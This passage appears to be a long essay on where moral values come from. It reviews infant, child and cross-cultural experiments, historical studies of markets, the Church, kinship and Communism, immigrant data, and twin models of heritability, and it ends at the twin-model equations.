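Testing children before they can talk is a more direct way to look for inherited values. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies aged 6 and 10 months a puppet that tried and failed to climb a steep hill. A helper then bumped the climber up the hill, and a hinderer bumped it down. Given a choice between the two, babies in both age groups tended to reach for the helper. The babies had nothing to gain from the climber's success, so the researchers concluded that infants evaluate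 individuals by how they treat others. Many readers saw this as a sign of innate morality.

Other psychologists soon pointed out that the climber bounced when it reached the top, and suggested that babies might simply like any character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015) tested this in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* by comparing the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the climber looked towards its goal. She reported that the climber's gaze drove the preference for the helper, which suggests that babies need to see what the climber is trying to do.

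The bigger problem is that the result has been hard to replicate. In a related experiment, one puppet helped another to open a box with a toy inside, and 75% of 9-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate this and failed both times. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tested the hill scenario again, using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

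The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. Its researchers registered their plan in advance and tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months at 37 laboratories on five continents. Of the 567 infants included in the analysis, 49.34% preferred the helper, almost exactly the share expected by chance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* calls this evidence against a preference for helpers in the hill experiment, and concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier studies had suggested, develops later or doesn't exist.

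The result doesn't exclude a small preference. Some of the babies saw a comparison version in which the characters pushed an inanimate object, so the 49.34% is based on fewer than 567 choices. If about half the babies saw the climber, the margin of error would be roughly plus or minus 6 percentage points. The data would then be compatible with a true rate of 54%, but not 75%.

In a newer study, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) used video calls to show 24 infants at home a bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always rolled the ball back, and another always ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared on the screen, 22 of the infants looked longer at the helpful one, which received 61% of their looking time on average.

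That preference almost disappeared when one of the rabbits was slightly inconsistent. In a second experiment, for example, one rabbit always took the ball, while the other returned it four times and then took it once. Of 48 infants, 27 looked longer at whichever rabbit had been more helpful overall. One of the planned analyses showed a preference, but the infants spent only 54% of their looking time on the more helpful rabbit, which was not reliably different from chance. In a third experiment, the inconsistent act came first, and the infants showed no preference. Real helpers are rarely perfect, so an ability that fails after one lapse would do little to help a baby judge the people around it.

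Woo and colleagues note that the combined results of earlier studies, including the failed replications, still suggest that babies prefer helpful characters. They also cite experiments in which babies preferred characters who comforted others, protected them or shared things fairly. But pooling published studies can exaggerate an effect if researchers tend not to publish failures, and ManyBabies avoided this problem by committing to its plan beforehand. The two results also don't directly contradict each other, because ManyBabies measured which character infants reached for after watching the hill scene, while the study of 11-month-olds measured which one they looked at after watching the ball scene. A baby may look longer at something without liking it more.

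Even if later research confirmed the preference, that would fall far short of showing that morality is innate. An 11-month-old has had hundreds of meals and cuddles from helpful people, and may have learned that it is good to be near them. In some studies the preference appears at three months, which leaves less time for learning, but choosing a pleasant companion is not the same as judging that someone acted wrongly. On the other hand, a firm failure to confirm the preference would not show that morality is entirely learned, because inherited traits can appear later in childhood, as adult teeth do.

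### Unequal shares

Researchers can measure how much older children value fairness by seeing what they will give up for it. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The children in each pair were of the same sex and similar age, and sat across from each other at an apparatus that held small food treats. One child could accept the division on offer or reject it, which left both with nothing.

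In some pairs, the unequal offers gave one treat to the child who decided and four to the other child. Rejecting such an offer meant giving up one treat so that the other child lost four. Psychologists call the tendency to do this disadvantageous inequity aversion. In other pairs, the unequal offers gave the deciding child four treats and the other child one. Rejecting these meant giving up four treats, and the tendency to do so is called advantageous inequity aversion. Every pair also received equal offers of one treat each. Children might reject offers for other reasons, such as not being hungry, so they counted as averse to inequality only if they rejected unequal offers more often than equal ones.

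Children in all seven societies came to reject getting less than their partner, by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada but only by about 10 in Mexico. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also came to reject getting more, and they did so several years later.

Children's aversion to getting the smaller share, the form that appeared everywhere, may have little to do with fairness. Blake and colleagues suggest that children who reject the smaller share may be applying a norm of equality to themselves first, or may not want a rival to get ahead. If rivalry is the reason, children who compete more should show the aversion earlier. The Mexican children came from a Maya village of about 500 people, where most pairs already knew each other, and they may have felt less envy. But *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* cites experiments in which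 people reject a small share even when nobody else's share is at stake, perhaps out of frustration at getting less than they could have.

Neither greed nor rivalry would lead a child to turn down four treats because another child would get only one, so a norm of fairness is a more likely explanation. Adults in Western societies particularly emphasize equality, which might also explain the Ugandan exception, because the children's schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. Blake and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a possibility, and that they would need to test Ugandan communities with similar norms but different schools. Children may also refuse the larger share to gain a reputation as good partners.

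In the hiring case, this pattern suggests that the rejected stranger would feel aggrieved almost anywhere, while the cousin's discomfort at an undeserved advantage would depend much more on where he grew up. The comparison is loose, since sharing treats involves neither merit nor family. The study also included no foragers, herders or small-scale gardeners, and a child who takes the larger share at 12 may refuse it as an adult.

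### Learning the local norm

If children inherited particular norms of sharing, they should share in much the same way wherever they grow up, unless their surroundings changed their behaviour. *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2013) reports on 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults from six societies, including foragers, herders, gardeners and city-dwellers. When children could benefit someone else without giving anything up, they did so more often as they got older, and the societies differed little. When generosity meant giving something up, children in every society became less generous as they approached middle childhood (about 6 to 12). After that, the societies diverged, and children's behaviour moved towards that of the adults around them. A review by Callaghan (2018) describes the same sequence, with similar sharing early in life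 and differences from around middle childhood when sharing means giving something up.

Children might resemble local adults for reasons unrelated to norms, such as shared poverty. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, therefore tested the effect of norms directly, with 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies. Each participant could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an absent, anonymous person of about the same age. Before choosing, participants watched a short video of a local adult. The adult said in one version that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, in another the reverse, and in a neutral version that both choices were fine.

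The adults saw only the neutral video before they chose. About 54% of Americans shared, compared with 20% of the Shuar of Ecuador and 20% of the Hadza of Tanzania. In seven of the societies, the adults then watched the other two videos and said which was more correct. People who considered the generous message more correct were more likely to have shared. So were people who lived where others considered it more correct, even after the researchers accounted for each person's own opinion. This is consistent with people following their neighbours' standards as well as their own, although with seven societies some other difference, such as wealth, could explain part of it.

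Among children who saw the neutral video, those in more generous societies began to share more from about age 8, and the link between children's and local adults' sharing became statistically reliable after about age 10. The researchers' estimates imply that a child with an even chance of sharing after the neutral video would have about an 81% chance after the video with the generous message and about a 27% chance after the one with the selfish message. The response to the generous message became reliable at about age 6 or 7 and seemed to grow through middle childhood, while the response to the selfish message showed little sign of growing.

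Both messages had similar effects in all six societies where the researchers compared them. A statistical model in which this responsiveness developed the same way in every society fitted the data better than one in which it developed differently. So children in different societies reacted similarly to a new norm, at around the age when their ordinary behaviour was becoming less alike. Joan Silk, one of the researchers, said in ASU Now's *Choose the generous reward* (2019) that "we are prepared to learn how to be good."

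An inherited capacity to learn norms explains this combination better than inherited norms do. If children were born with a norm of equal sharing, we would have to explain why the Shuar and the Hadza lose it and why it weakens everywhere in early childhood. A capacity to learn whatever norm prevails would lead children to become generous adults in some places and less generous ones in others. It would also explain why a stranger's brief remarks on a screen could make children more or less generous.

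The evidence is less decisive about whether the capacity itself is inherited. Adults everywhere praise, scold and instruct children, so children could learn from experience that they benefit from doing what adults call right. This is a version of Heyes's argument against inferring that a trait is innate because it is universal. On average, only about 40 children in each society saw each video, and their ages ranged widely, so the comparison between societies could have missed moderate differences in how the capacity develops. A child who shares after an adult has called sharing right may be obeying that adult rather than following what she takes to be a norm of her community.

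### Kohlberg's stages

Long before these experiments, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that moral reasoning develops in the same order everywhere. He asked people about dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and classified their reasons rather than their verdicts. Children begin by reasoning about how to avoid punishment. They then consider, in turn, what they can gain by exchange, what the people close to them will approve of, and what law and order require. Some adults go on to reason about a social contract and individual rights, and a few reach a sixth stage, where they appeal to universal principles of justice.

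*Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct* (Jia and Krettenauer, 2017) cites a 2007 review by John Gibbs, John Snarey and others that covered 75 studies in 23 countries. The review concluded that the first four of Kohlberg's stages of moral development may be universal. But in a 1985 review, Snarey had found the higher stages mostly among urban, middle-class people and hardly at all in traditional villages. Kohlberg could reply that villagers had less occasion to develop that far. Critics argued that he had mistaken the habits of educated Westerners for maturity. People who have been to school have practised justifying abstract principles to a stranger, and may score higher for that reason alone.

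Kohlberg developed his theory in the American Midwest in the 1950s, and it centers on justice and individual rights. Critics object that it neglects interdependence and social harmony, so a person who resolves a dilemma by preserving family harmony looks less developed than one who cites a right. Jia and Krettenauer asked 109 Chinese students to describe a highly moral person and compared the answers with a list from mostly Western research. Only the Chinese list included "patriotic" and "filial piety", which supports the objection. But only the Western list included "obedient", "humble" and "follows the rules", which does not suggest that Westerners think of morality as independence from society. The studies reasonably support a common early sequence of reasoning, but not Kohlberg's view of where it should end.

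### Maturing and learning at the same time

An eight-year-old has a more mature brain than a four-year-old and has also spent twice as long among adults. In all these studies of children, age measures both, so a change that occurs at the same age everywhere could come from maturation or from something adults everywhere do with children of that age, such as giving them chores or expecting them to look after younger siblings.

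Mexican children started to reject a smaller share years after American children did, which suggests that maturation alone does not determine the timing. In the three societies that had both aversions, children objected to getting less before they objected to getting more. This order is harder to interpret. Children may have needed to develop the self-control to give up four treats, or adults may simply take longer to teach a norm that requires giving up so much.

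Blake and colleagues propose studying how schooling and personal relationships affect children within a single population, and systematically exposing some children to fair or unfair behaviour. Comparing children of the same age would hold maturation roughly constant and show how learning affects their behaviour. But it could not isolate the effect of maturation, because every child learns from other people, and what children learn from an example may depend on how mature they are. If a ten-year-old gives up a reward after watching the generous video and a five-year-old does not, the older child may have more self-control or may have had five more years of praise and scolding.

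## Do institutions create values, or only reward behaviour?

Adults everywhere teach children norms, but the norms differ, perhaps partly because the adults live under different institutions. Suppose officials hire fewer relatives in countries where examiners vet appointments and courts punish nepotism. These institutions may change only an official's incentives, so that she still thinks she owes her cousin a post but does not offer it because she is afraid of losing her own. Or they may change her values too, so that after ten years of marking anonymous exam papers she comes to think favouritism is wrong and teaches her children the same. It is also possible that the values came first, and that citizens who already resented favouritism demanded the examinations.

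These explanations make different predictions about what happens when sanctions stop, people move or an institution arrives from outside.

| Event | If the institution changes only incentives | If the institution changes values | If values produced the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sanctions stop | Conduct changes quickly | Conduct persists for years, perhaps generations | Conduct persists |
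| People move to another country | They soon behave like their new neighbours | They keep their old values, especially after long exposure to the institution | They keep their old values, however long they lived under the institution |
| Outsiders impose the institution on some communities but not others | Conduct differs only while the sanctions last | Values come to differ | Values stay alike |

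Cases where outsiders impose an institution are the most informative, because people's values can't have produced an institution that somebody else chose for them. Such cases are rare, so researchers have often had to work with correlations. More than one explanation can also be true at the same time. Officials may obey a rule at first out of fear, come to believe in it, and later vote to strengthen it.

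### Sharing with strangers

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people who depend on markets treat strangers more fairly. The researchers ran economic games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers, Samburu herders in Kenya, workers in Accra, Ghana, and residents of Missouri. The players were anonymous, and the sum at stake was one day's local wage.

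In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with a partner, who must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the partner can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker can pay to punish the divider. If the stake is $100, the onlooker has $50 and can spend $10 of it to take $30 from a divider who made a low offer.

Henrich and colleagues measured market integration as the percentage of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished, and averaged it across each community. Population averages ranged from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and Missouri. They also recorded whether each player belonged to a world religion, defined as Christianity or Islam. The table shows the increase in offers their estimates predict, in percentage points of the stake, after adjusting for age, sex, education,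 income, wealth, household size and community size.

| Game | 20 points more market integration | Belonging to a world religion | Full market integration and a world religion, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 3.4 | 6.4 | 23 |
| Ultimatum | 2.0 | 10.4 | 20 |
| Third-party punishment | 2.2 | 0.5 | 11 |

Average offers in the dictator game ranged from 26% to 47% across the populations, so the predicted difference of 23 points is about as large as the whole range.

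Fear of punishment doesn't explain why people in more market-integrated places make higher offers. Market integration predicted offers at least as strongly in the dictator game, where nobody can punish a low offer, as in the other games. In the two games that allowed punishment, the estimates for markets and religion did not change when Henrich and colleagues added each population's average willingness to punish to their model. Once they controlled for community size, people in more market-integrated places were more willing to accept low offers in the ultimatum game, which gave players there less reason to fear rejection, but they still offered more.

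The games therefore suggest that people in market societies have learned a norm of fairness that they follow without enforcement. It is less clear whether they also value fairness more broadly. Henrich and colleagues think that cash and anonymity lead players to apply whatever norm they have for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. A forager who keeps most of the money when his partner is anonymous may still share generously with everyone in his camp. Some players may also have doubted that their choices were anonymous, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the results.

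The evidence about religion is much weaker. On average, 89% of people in each population belonged to a world religion, and the few who did not were unevenly spread across continents. When Henrich and colleagues compared people only with others on the same continent, the link between religion and offers disappeared, but the link between markets and offers remained.

Markets are not necessary for generous offers either. The Au of New Guinea bought only 1% of their calories but made fairly high offers, as they had in an earlier round of the project. Henrich and colleagues added a second New Guinea population, the Sursurunga, and found the same pattern. Market integration accounted for 52% of the variation in average dictator offers across all 15 populations, and for 71% without the Au. Among individuals, all the predictors together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in those offers.

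Willingness to punish depended more on community size. The model predicts that the most common choice in a community of 50 people is to let any offer pass, while in a community of 5,000 it is to punish any offer below an equal split. The researchers argue that gossip and reputation restrain people in a small camp, but in a large community strangers must be willing to enforce norms at a loss to themselves.

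These results challenge the theory that people are fair to strangers because they mistakenly apply instincts that evolved for dealing with relatives and friends. People in small communities presumably have the same instincts, but they made lower offers on average and punished less. But the correlations don't show that markets created the norm. Traders may prefer to do business with communities that already treat strangers fairly, and Henrich and colleagues think that markets and fairness norms helped each other spread.

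### Kinship and the medieval Church

Family institutions are much older than most markets, and they reward different conduct. A member of a clan gains from loyalty and obedience to elders, while someone who lives apart from relatives has to get along with strangers. In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019) argue that the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church dissolved Europe's clans without intending the psychological consequences. From about 500 CE it began to restrict marriage between relatives, eventually forbidding it even between sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy, legal adoption and arranged marriage, and often required newlyweds to set up their own households.

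Schulz and colleagues calculated how long each country's population had lived under the Western Church, allowing for migration after 1500. They compared this with a scale combining 17 measures of individualism, conformity and treatment of strangers, and found a correlation of 0.63. After they controlled for geography, an extra 500 years under the Western Church was associated with differences of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations in measures such as respect for tradition and relative trust in outsiders. The Eastern Church never adopted such a broad ban on cousin marriage, and exposure to it showed no consistent relationship with these measures. This suggests that marriage rules mattered more than Christianity in general, though fewer countries were exposed to the Eastern Church.

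Countries also differ in wealth and government, so Schulz and colleagues compared regions within the same country. Across regions of Italy, Spain, France and Turkey, exposure to the Western Church accounted for about 77% of the variation in cousin marriage, or 41% when Turkey is excluded. People in regions with more cousin marriage tended to be less trusting and more conformist.

The Italian data cover behaviour as well as opinions. In provinces where cousin marriage was twice as common, people gave about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 inhabitants. The average was 28 bags. Anonymous blood donation is a good test of concern for strangers because the donor never learns who benefits. Italians from provinces with more cousin marriage also borrowed more from family and friends and used fewer cheques. That evidence is harder to interpret, because people might also avoid banks if the local ones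 are bad.

Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no historical experiment that decisively tests their theory. Bishops may have found it easiest to enforce the marriage rules where family ties were already loosening, in which case values would partly explain the institution. The Church also brought learning and contact with distant places, which could have changed values too. The regional results mostly held when the researchers adjusted for medieval universities, monasteries and integration into the Roman Empire, but they could not adjust for influences they had not measured.

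*Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (Enke, 2019) addresses the content of morality more directly, using a database of ethnographers' descriptions of 1,311 pre-industrial ethnic groups. Enke scored each group's kinship tightness from 0 to 1, according to whether people lived in extended families, stayed with parents after marriage, traced descent through lineages and lived in localised clans.

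Groups with the tightest kinship scored about 1.16 standard deviations higher than those with the loosest on loyalty to the local community, and 1.27 higher on favouritism towards the group. These estimates come from only 83 and 61 groups, respectively. Enke measured favouritism by how much more acceptable people found violence against outsiders than against members of their own group. He measured purity by the length of taboos on sex after childbirth, which is a doubtful measure because parents may follow such taboos to space births rather than out of disgust.

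Enke also matched people's survey answers with their ancestors' kinship systems. People whose ancestors had loose kinship ties reported more guilt relative to shame, and were more willing to punish wrongs done to others relative to avenging wrongs done to themselves. Guilt can restrain someone when nobody is watching, while shame depends more on exposure. This fits the theory that members of tight families can monitor each other, but people who deal with strangers need to restrain themselves.

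Enke assumes that kinship came first and shaped morality. In support, he shows that the prevalence of malaria and dependence on hunting and gathering together account for almost a quarter of the variation in kinship tightness. Where travel exposes people to disease, they have reason to stay among relatives. People's values did not cause malaria, but disease may also have affected morality other than through kinship, for instance by making people wary of outsiders. Enke accepts that moral values could also have influenced kinship.

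### Neighbours are not independent cases

Suppose historians find that 20 neighbouring countries were under the same church and now have similar values. The countries may have borrowed their values from one another, or inherited them from a shared past unrelated to the church. Treating them as 20 separate tests of whether the church shaped their values would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) showed how serious this problem can be by examining 27 studies that linked present conditions to the distant past. Kelly replaced the historical variable in each study with spatial noise, which is random numbers generated so that nearby places have similar numbers. In most cases, the noise predicted present conditions at least as well as the historical variable had. A strong statistical result in such a study may therefore reflect little more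 than the similarity of neighbouring places.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. If countries fall into equal groups, and all members of a group had the same institution, then

effective number of cases = number of countries ÷ (1 + (countries per group − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation, within groups, of whatever the institution doesn't explain. With 60 countries in groups of five and r = 0.6, the study has about 18 effective cases. The margin of error is then about 1.8 times as wide as it would be with 60 independent countries. An estimate that seemed to be three standard errors from zero is really only about 1.6 standard errors away, which could easily be chance.

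Schulz and colleagues tried to deal with the problem by recalculating their margins of error to allow for geographical closeness and shared ancestry, and report that the country results generally held up. Their comparisons of regions within countries also help, though neighbouring provinces can copy one another too.

Enke compared pairs of ethnic groups that lived in the same country and whose territories had centres at most 500 kilometres apart. The group with tighter kinship was still less likely to believe in a god who cared about human morality, and still more likely to have village-level government. The worldwide data had also linked tight kinship to weaker government above the local level, but in these pairs that link fell to almost exactly zero. At least that part of the worldwide pattern may therefore come from differences between larger regions rather than from kinship.

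Adjusted margins of error depend on how far researchers assume the similarity between neighbours extends. Kelly therefore recommends that they report how strongly errors in neighbouring places are correlated and test their results against artificial noise.

### Which changes first?

Timing might show whether values or institutions come first. Schwartz (2009), in *Causes of Culture*, points out that national differences in values are very stable. He measured embeddedness, a cultural emphasis on tradition, obedience and group solidarity, in 21 countries at two times about seven years apart. The scores correlated at 0.90, even though Poland, Hungary and China had been through major social change. He concludes that recent conditions are unlikely to be the main causes of cultural differences. However, the correlation compares only countries' relative positions, so a change that affected all of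 them equally would not show up.

Schwartz also thinks that values and institutions influence each other. In 64 countries, scores for embeddedness and its opposite, autonomy, accounted for 19% of the change in income per head between 1950 and 2004. Together with scores for equality and hierarchy, they accounted for 34% of the change in democracy between 1972 and 2002. He argues that autonomy encourages innovation and supports the idea that citizens can govern themselves. But his value scores date from 1995, after most of both periods had passed, so people may have come to value autonomy because they had grown richer and freer.

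To avoid such circular explanations, Schwartz proposes that a cause of culture must come well before the values it explains, have a plausible way of affecting them, and not depend on them. It should come at least 20 years before the values are measured, because people form many of their values in their teens and the average survey respondent is 35 to 40. He found more embeddedness in countries with diverse ethnic groups, a short history of viable states and a historically Muslim majority. Even a long gap may not ensure that the cause is independent of values, since some early states may have survived because their people already held values that suited them.

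Some moral attitudes seem to respond much faster. In *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* (2024), Kirkland, Van Lange and colleagues counted moral words such as "respect" and "disgust" in a sample of six billion Twitter posts from 2012 to 2020. In American cities, a rise of 0.1 in the Gini index, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, was associated with 6.5% more moral words. Inequality in one year also predicted moral language in the next, after the researchers controlled for current inequality and earlier language. They suggest that people who think society is falling apart try to restore order by moralising. If so, economic conditions may bring existing values to mind more often without changing them. We can't tell from this study whether the values changed, because someone who tweets about respect more often doesn't necessarily value it more.

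### Institutions imposed from outside

After the Second World War, the victorious powers divided Germany, and people on either side did not choose their economic system by a free vote. East Germans lived with extensive redistribution and heavy state intervention until 1990, when they came under West Germany's institutions. If Communism had only changed their incentives, their views should soon have matched those of West Germans.

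Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. An earlier version of the paper reports that differences in economic circumstances did not account for the gap. It was widest among older people, who had lived under Communism longest, as we would expect if the system had changed their values. East Germans' views were moving towards those of West Germans, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap would close completely in one to two generations.

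That forecast now looks optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* reports that East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed significantly. The difference also appears among people born after reunification, which suggests that parents pass on their views.

A survey answer can reflect what people expect of an institution as well as what they value. A woman who worked for 30 years in a state that promised to support her in old age may think the government owes her a pension, even if she has no general belief in equality. This could explain part of the gap among older East Germans. It can't explain the views of people born after 1990, to whom the Communist state never promised anything, though some of them may want redistribution because they live in poorer regions.

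A more serious objection is that the two populations were never alike. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020), the economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that the regions on either side of the later border already differed socially and economically before the war. They also pointed out that about a fifth of East Germany's population fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and that those who left differed from those who stayed. If opponents of state control were more likely to leave, their departure would have made the East more favourable to state control and the West less so. It could also help explain why the gap is wider among older people, since the migrants came from the older generations. The division of Germany is still good evidence that preferences outlast institutions, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how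 much Communism changed those preferences.

The Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, shows that an institution can weaken the value it enforces. From the early seventeenth century the kingdom had courts, juries, police and taxes, while its neighbours lived in independent villages and chiefdoms. In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn and colleagues (2017) compared people whose ancestors came from just inside and just outside the kingdom, using games in which players could cheat for money without anyone knowing. Descendants of the Kuba cheated more, the opposite of what would be expected if living under a strong state taught people to respect rules.

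Lowes and colleagues explain this by arguing that where police and courts deter theft, parents have less need to make their children feel that stealing is wrong, so the next generation may obey mainly when somebody is watching. Similarly, if an examination board reliably blocks nepotism, officials may give little thought to whether nepotism is wrong. Alternatively, the kingdom's rulers may have used their power unfairly and so taught people to distrust rules. Either way, the result contradicts the assumption that people internalise whatever their institutions enforce. But it comes from one kingdom, and other states may have different effects.

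Evidence from China comes closer to an experiment. Paddy rice takes a great deal of labour, and farmers have to share water, so they depend on each other more than wheat farmers do. Rice-growing and wheat-growing regions also differ in climate and history, so ordinary comparisons between them are unreliable. But after the Communist revolution, the government assigned people to two similar state farms in northern China, one growing rice and the other wheat. In *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic than people assigned to farm wheat* (2024), Thomas Talhelm and Xiawei Dong tested 234 of the farmers.

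The rice farmers were less individualistic and favoured friends over strangers more strongly. They were also more likely to group objects by relationship, for example pairing a rabbit with a carrot rather than with a dog. Because the farmers did not choose their crop, their earlier values are unlikely to explain the differences. The study suggests that such differences can appear within a single generation, much faster than the medieval history of kinship might lead us to expect.

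Even so, the study compares only two farms. Testing more people on each would measure the difference more precisely, but it could not rule out other causes, such as a domineering manager on one farm. Any institutional influence most likely comes from the system of shared irrigation and exchanged labour rather than from rice itself, and the farmers still worked within that system when Talhelm and Dong tested them. A rice farmer who favours his friends may therefore have come to value loyalty, or he may simply know that he will need their help at the next harvest.

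### Taking values abroad

Other researchers have held institutions constant and compared people from different cultures. United Nations diplomats in New York could be compared this way because diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines until 2002. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, found that diplomats from more corrupt countries left significantly more fines unpaid. All of the diplomats faced the same streets and the same lack of local punishment, so the difference must have come from something they brought with them. Schulz and colleagues used the same records for 149 countries and found fewer unpaid tickets among diplomats from countries with long exposure to the Western Church.

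In 2002 the city gained the power to confiscate offenders' diplomatic plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98%. Enforcement changed the diplomats' behaviour, but their respect for parking rules is unlikely to have grown so quickly. The earlier differences between countries showed what some diplomats would do without enforcement.

The diplomats' home governments still employed them, though, and a diplomat from a well-run ministry might have paid his fines because a scandal would end his career. The ticket data therefore can't fully separate the diplomats' values from the incentives their governments gave them.

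This problem is smaller for ordinary immigrants, since few of them work for the country they left. In *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution* (2011), Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal compared the views of immigrants in Europe on redistribution with the average view in their countries of birth. Immigrants from countries with more support for redistribution also supported it more themselves. The average view in the birth country predicted immigrants' views about as strongly as their household income did, and the relationship remained strong among their children. It was weaker among immigrants who had assimilated more, which suggests that the new society also influences their views.

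People who emigrate differ from their compatriots. They may be more ambitious, for example, and so less keen on taxes. But if emigrants from every country were less favourable to redistribution by the same amount, the ranking of countries would not change. Selection could create the link between immigrants' views and those of their home countries only if it varied by country, for instance if unusually egalitarian people left egalitarian countries. Luttmer and Singhal concluded that selective migration could not easily explain their results. Immigrants from countries with more support for redistribution were also more likely to vote for parties that favoured it, so they were not merely repeating answers learned at home.

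Immigrants' children provide a stricter test because they never lived under the institutions of their parents' homeland. Schulz and colleagues compared immigrants' children who grew up in the same European country. Those whose mothers came from countries with more intensive kinship were more conformist, less individualistic and less trusting of strangers. A one standard deviation increase in kinship intensity went with a difference of 8% to 12% of a standard deviation in their answers. Two groups that far apart overlap by at least 95%, so knowing the mother's country barely helps predict a particular child's answers.

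The pattern also held among families from countries that had spent less than 120 years under the Western Church's marriage rules, although the smaller sample made the estimates less precise. This makes it less likely that some other legacy of European Christianity explains the link between kinship and values. Schulz and colleagues then compared people whose families came from the same country but spoke the languages of different ethnic groups. The link remained, so differences between the governments the parents had lived under can't account for all of it.

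Effects that outlast an institution by generations must be inherited somehow. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that this inheritance could be genetic as well as cultural. They consider cultural transmission more important because values differ even between regions of the same European country, in ways that fit relatively recent historical events.

Serfdom, a much older institution, seems to have had a similar effect on the values of some Americans. Schwartz describes research by Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler on Americans whose ancestors came from various European countries. Some of those countries never had serfdom, while others abolished it at different times between 1600 and 1861. The more recently a country had freed its peasants, the less Americans with ancestors from that country valued autonomy. These Americans shared a government and had never been serfs, so serfdom could not have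 been rewarding their obedience. Their ancestors' countries also differed in other ways, such as wealth and schooling, which might explain some of the pattern.

Studies of immigrants separate the effects of culture from those of courts, schools and welfare systems better than from those of kinship, because families can bring kinship institutions with them. If members of a clan settle in the same city, lend each other money and arrange their children's marriages, a daughter may defer to her elders because they can still cut her off. Her obedience would then depend on present incentives, even though she has always lived in a country with no clans of its own. Comparing her with the children of immigrants whose relatives stayed behind would help to show whether she has internalised the value or is responding to her family's power.

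## Why do people in one society differ, and can each source be given a share?

Courts, churches and kinship systems may explain differences between countries, but most of the variance in people's values lies within countries. Two sisters who went to the same school and church can disagree about how much tradition matters. Their disagreement belongs largely to the personal component of values, which comes from temperament, experience and reflection. Psychologists have tried to measure how much genes, families and individual experience contribute to such differences, mostly by comparing twins. Their percentages help explain why people differ, but can't show how much of any one person's values comes from each source.

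### How values change over a life

According to the psychologist Dan McAdams, children begin to organise their lives around their own goals and values at about seven or eight. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, gave a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values to German twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. Both generations ranked benevolence at or near the top and power last. The children cared more about pleasure and excitement, and the parents more about self-direction, security and power. Ageing may explain some of these differences, but the parents also grew up when Germany was different, so comparing the generations can't show how anyone's values changed.

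Following the same people over time avoids this problem. When Taciano Milfont and colleagues questioned several thousand New Zealand adults over three years, people who held a value more strongly than most at the start usually still did at the end. Values do shift, though, and in 2009 Anat Bardi and colleagues reported from four longitudinal studies that the shifts follow Schwartz's circle. When one value became more important to people, its neighbours tended to become more important too, and the values opposite less so. People who had been through more life-changing events changed more.

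A new job or country may change people's values, but people also choose jobs and countries that suit the values they already have. In 2014 Bardi and other colleagues followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three studies, people's values suited their new surroundings from early on. The migrants, whose lives had changed most, showed the clearest signs of later adaptation. So if civil servants value impartiality more than other people do, that wouldn't show that the civil service taught them to, since impartial people may have been more likely to apply.

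Reflection is harder to study because researchers can't easily make people reflect without also influencing them. The American psychologist Milton Rokeach showed students that they and their classmates had ranked freedom well above equality, and suggested that they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. More than a year later, these students still ranked equality higher, on average, than students who had not done the exercise. They may have noticed an inconsistency and thought it through, or felt ashamed because a professor had pointed it out.

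### Comparing twins

Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how much they value obedience, their greater genetic similarity may be the reason.

The simplest twin model divides the variance in a value into three shares. A is the share associated with genetic differences, or heritability. C is the share associated with surroundings that make twins alike, such as their family's religion. E is the share associated with whatever makes twins in the same family differ, such as separate friends or an illness, and it also includes errors of measurement. If rMZ and rDZ are the correlations between identical and fraternal twins, the model implies that

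rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

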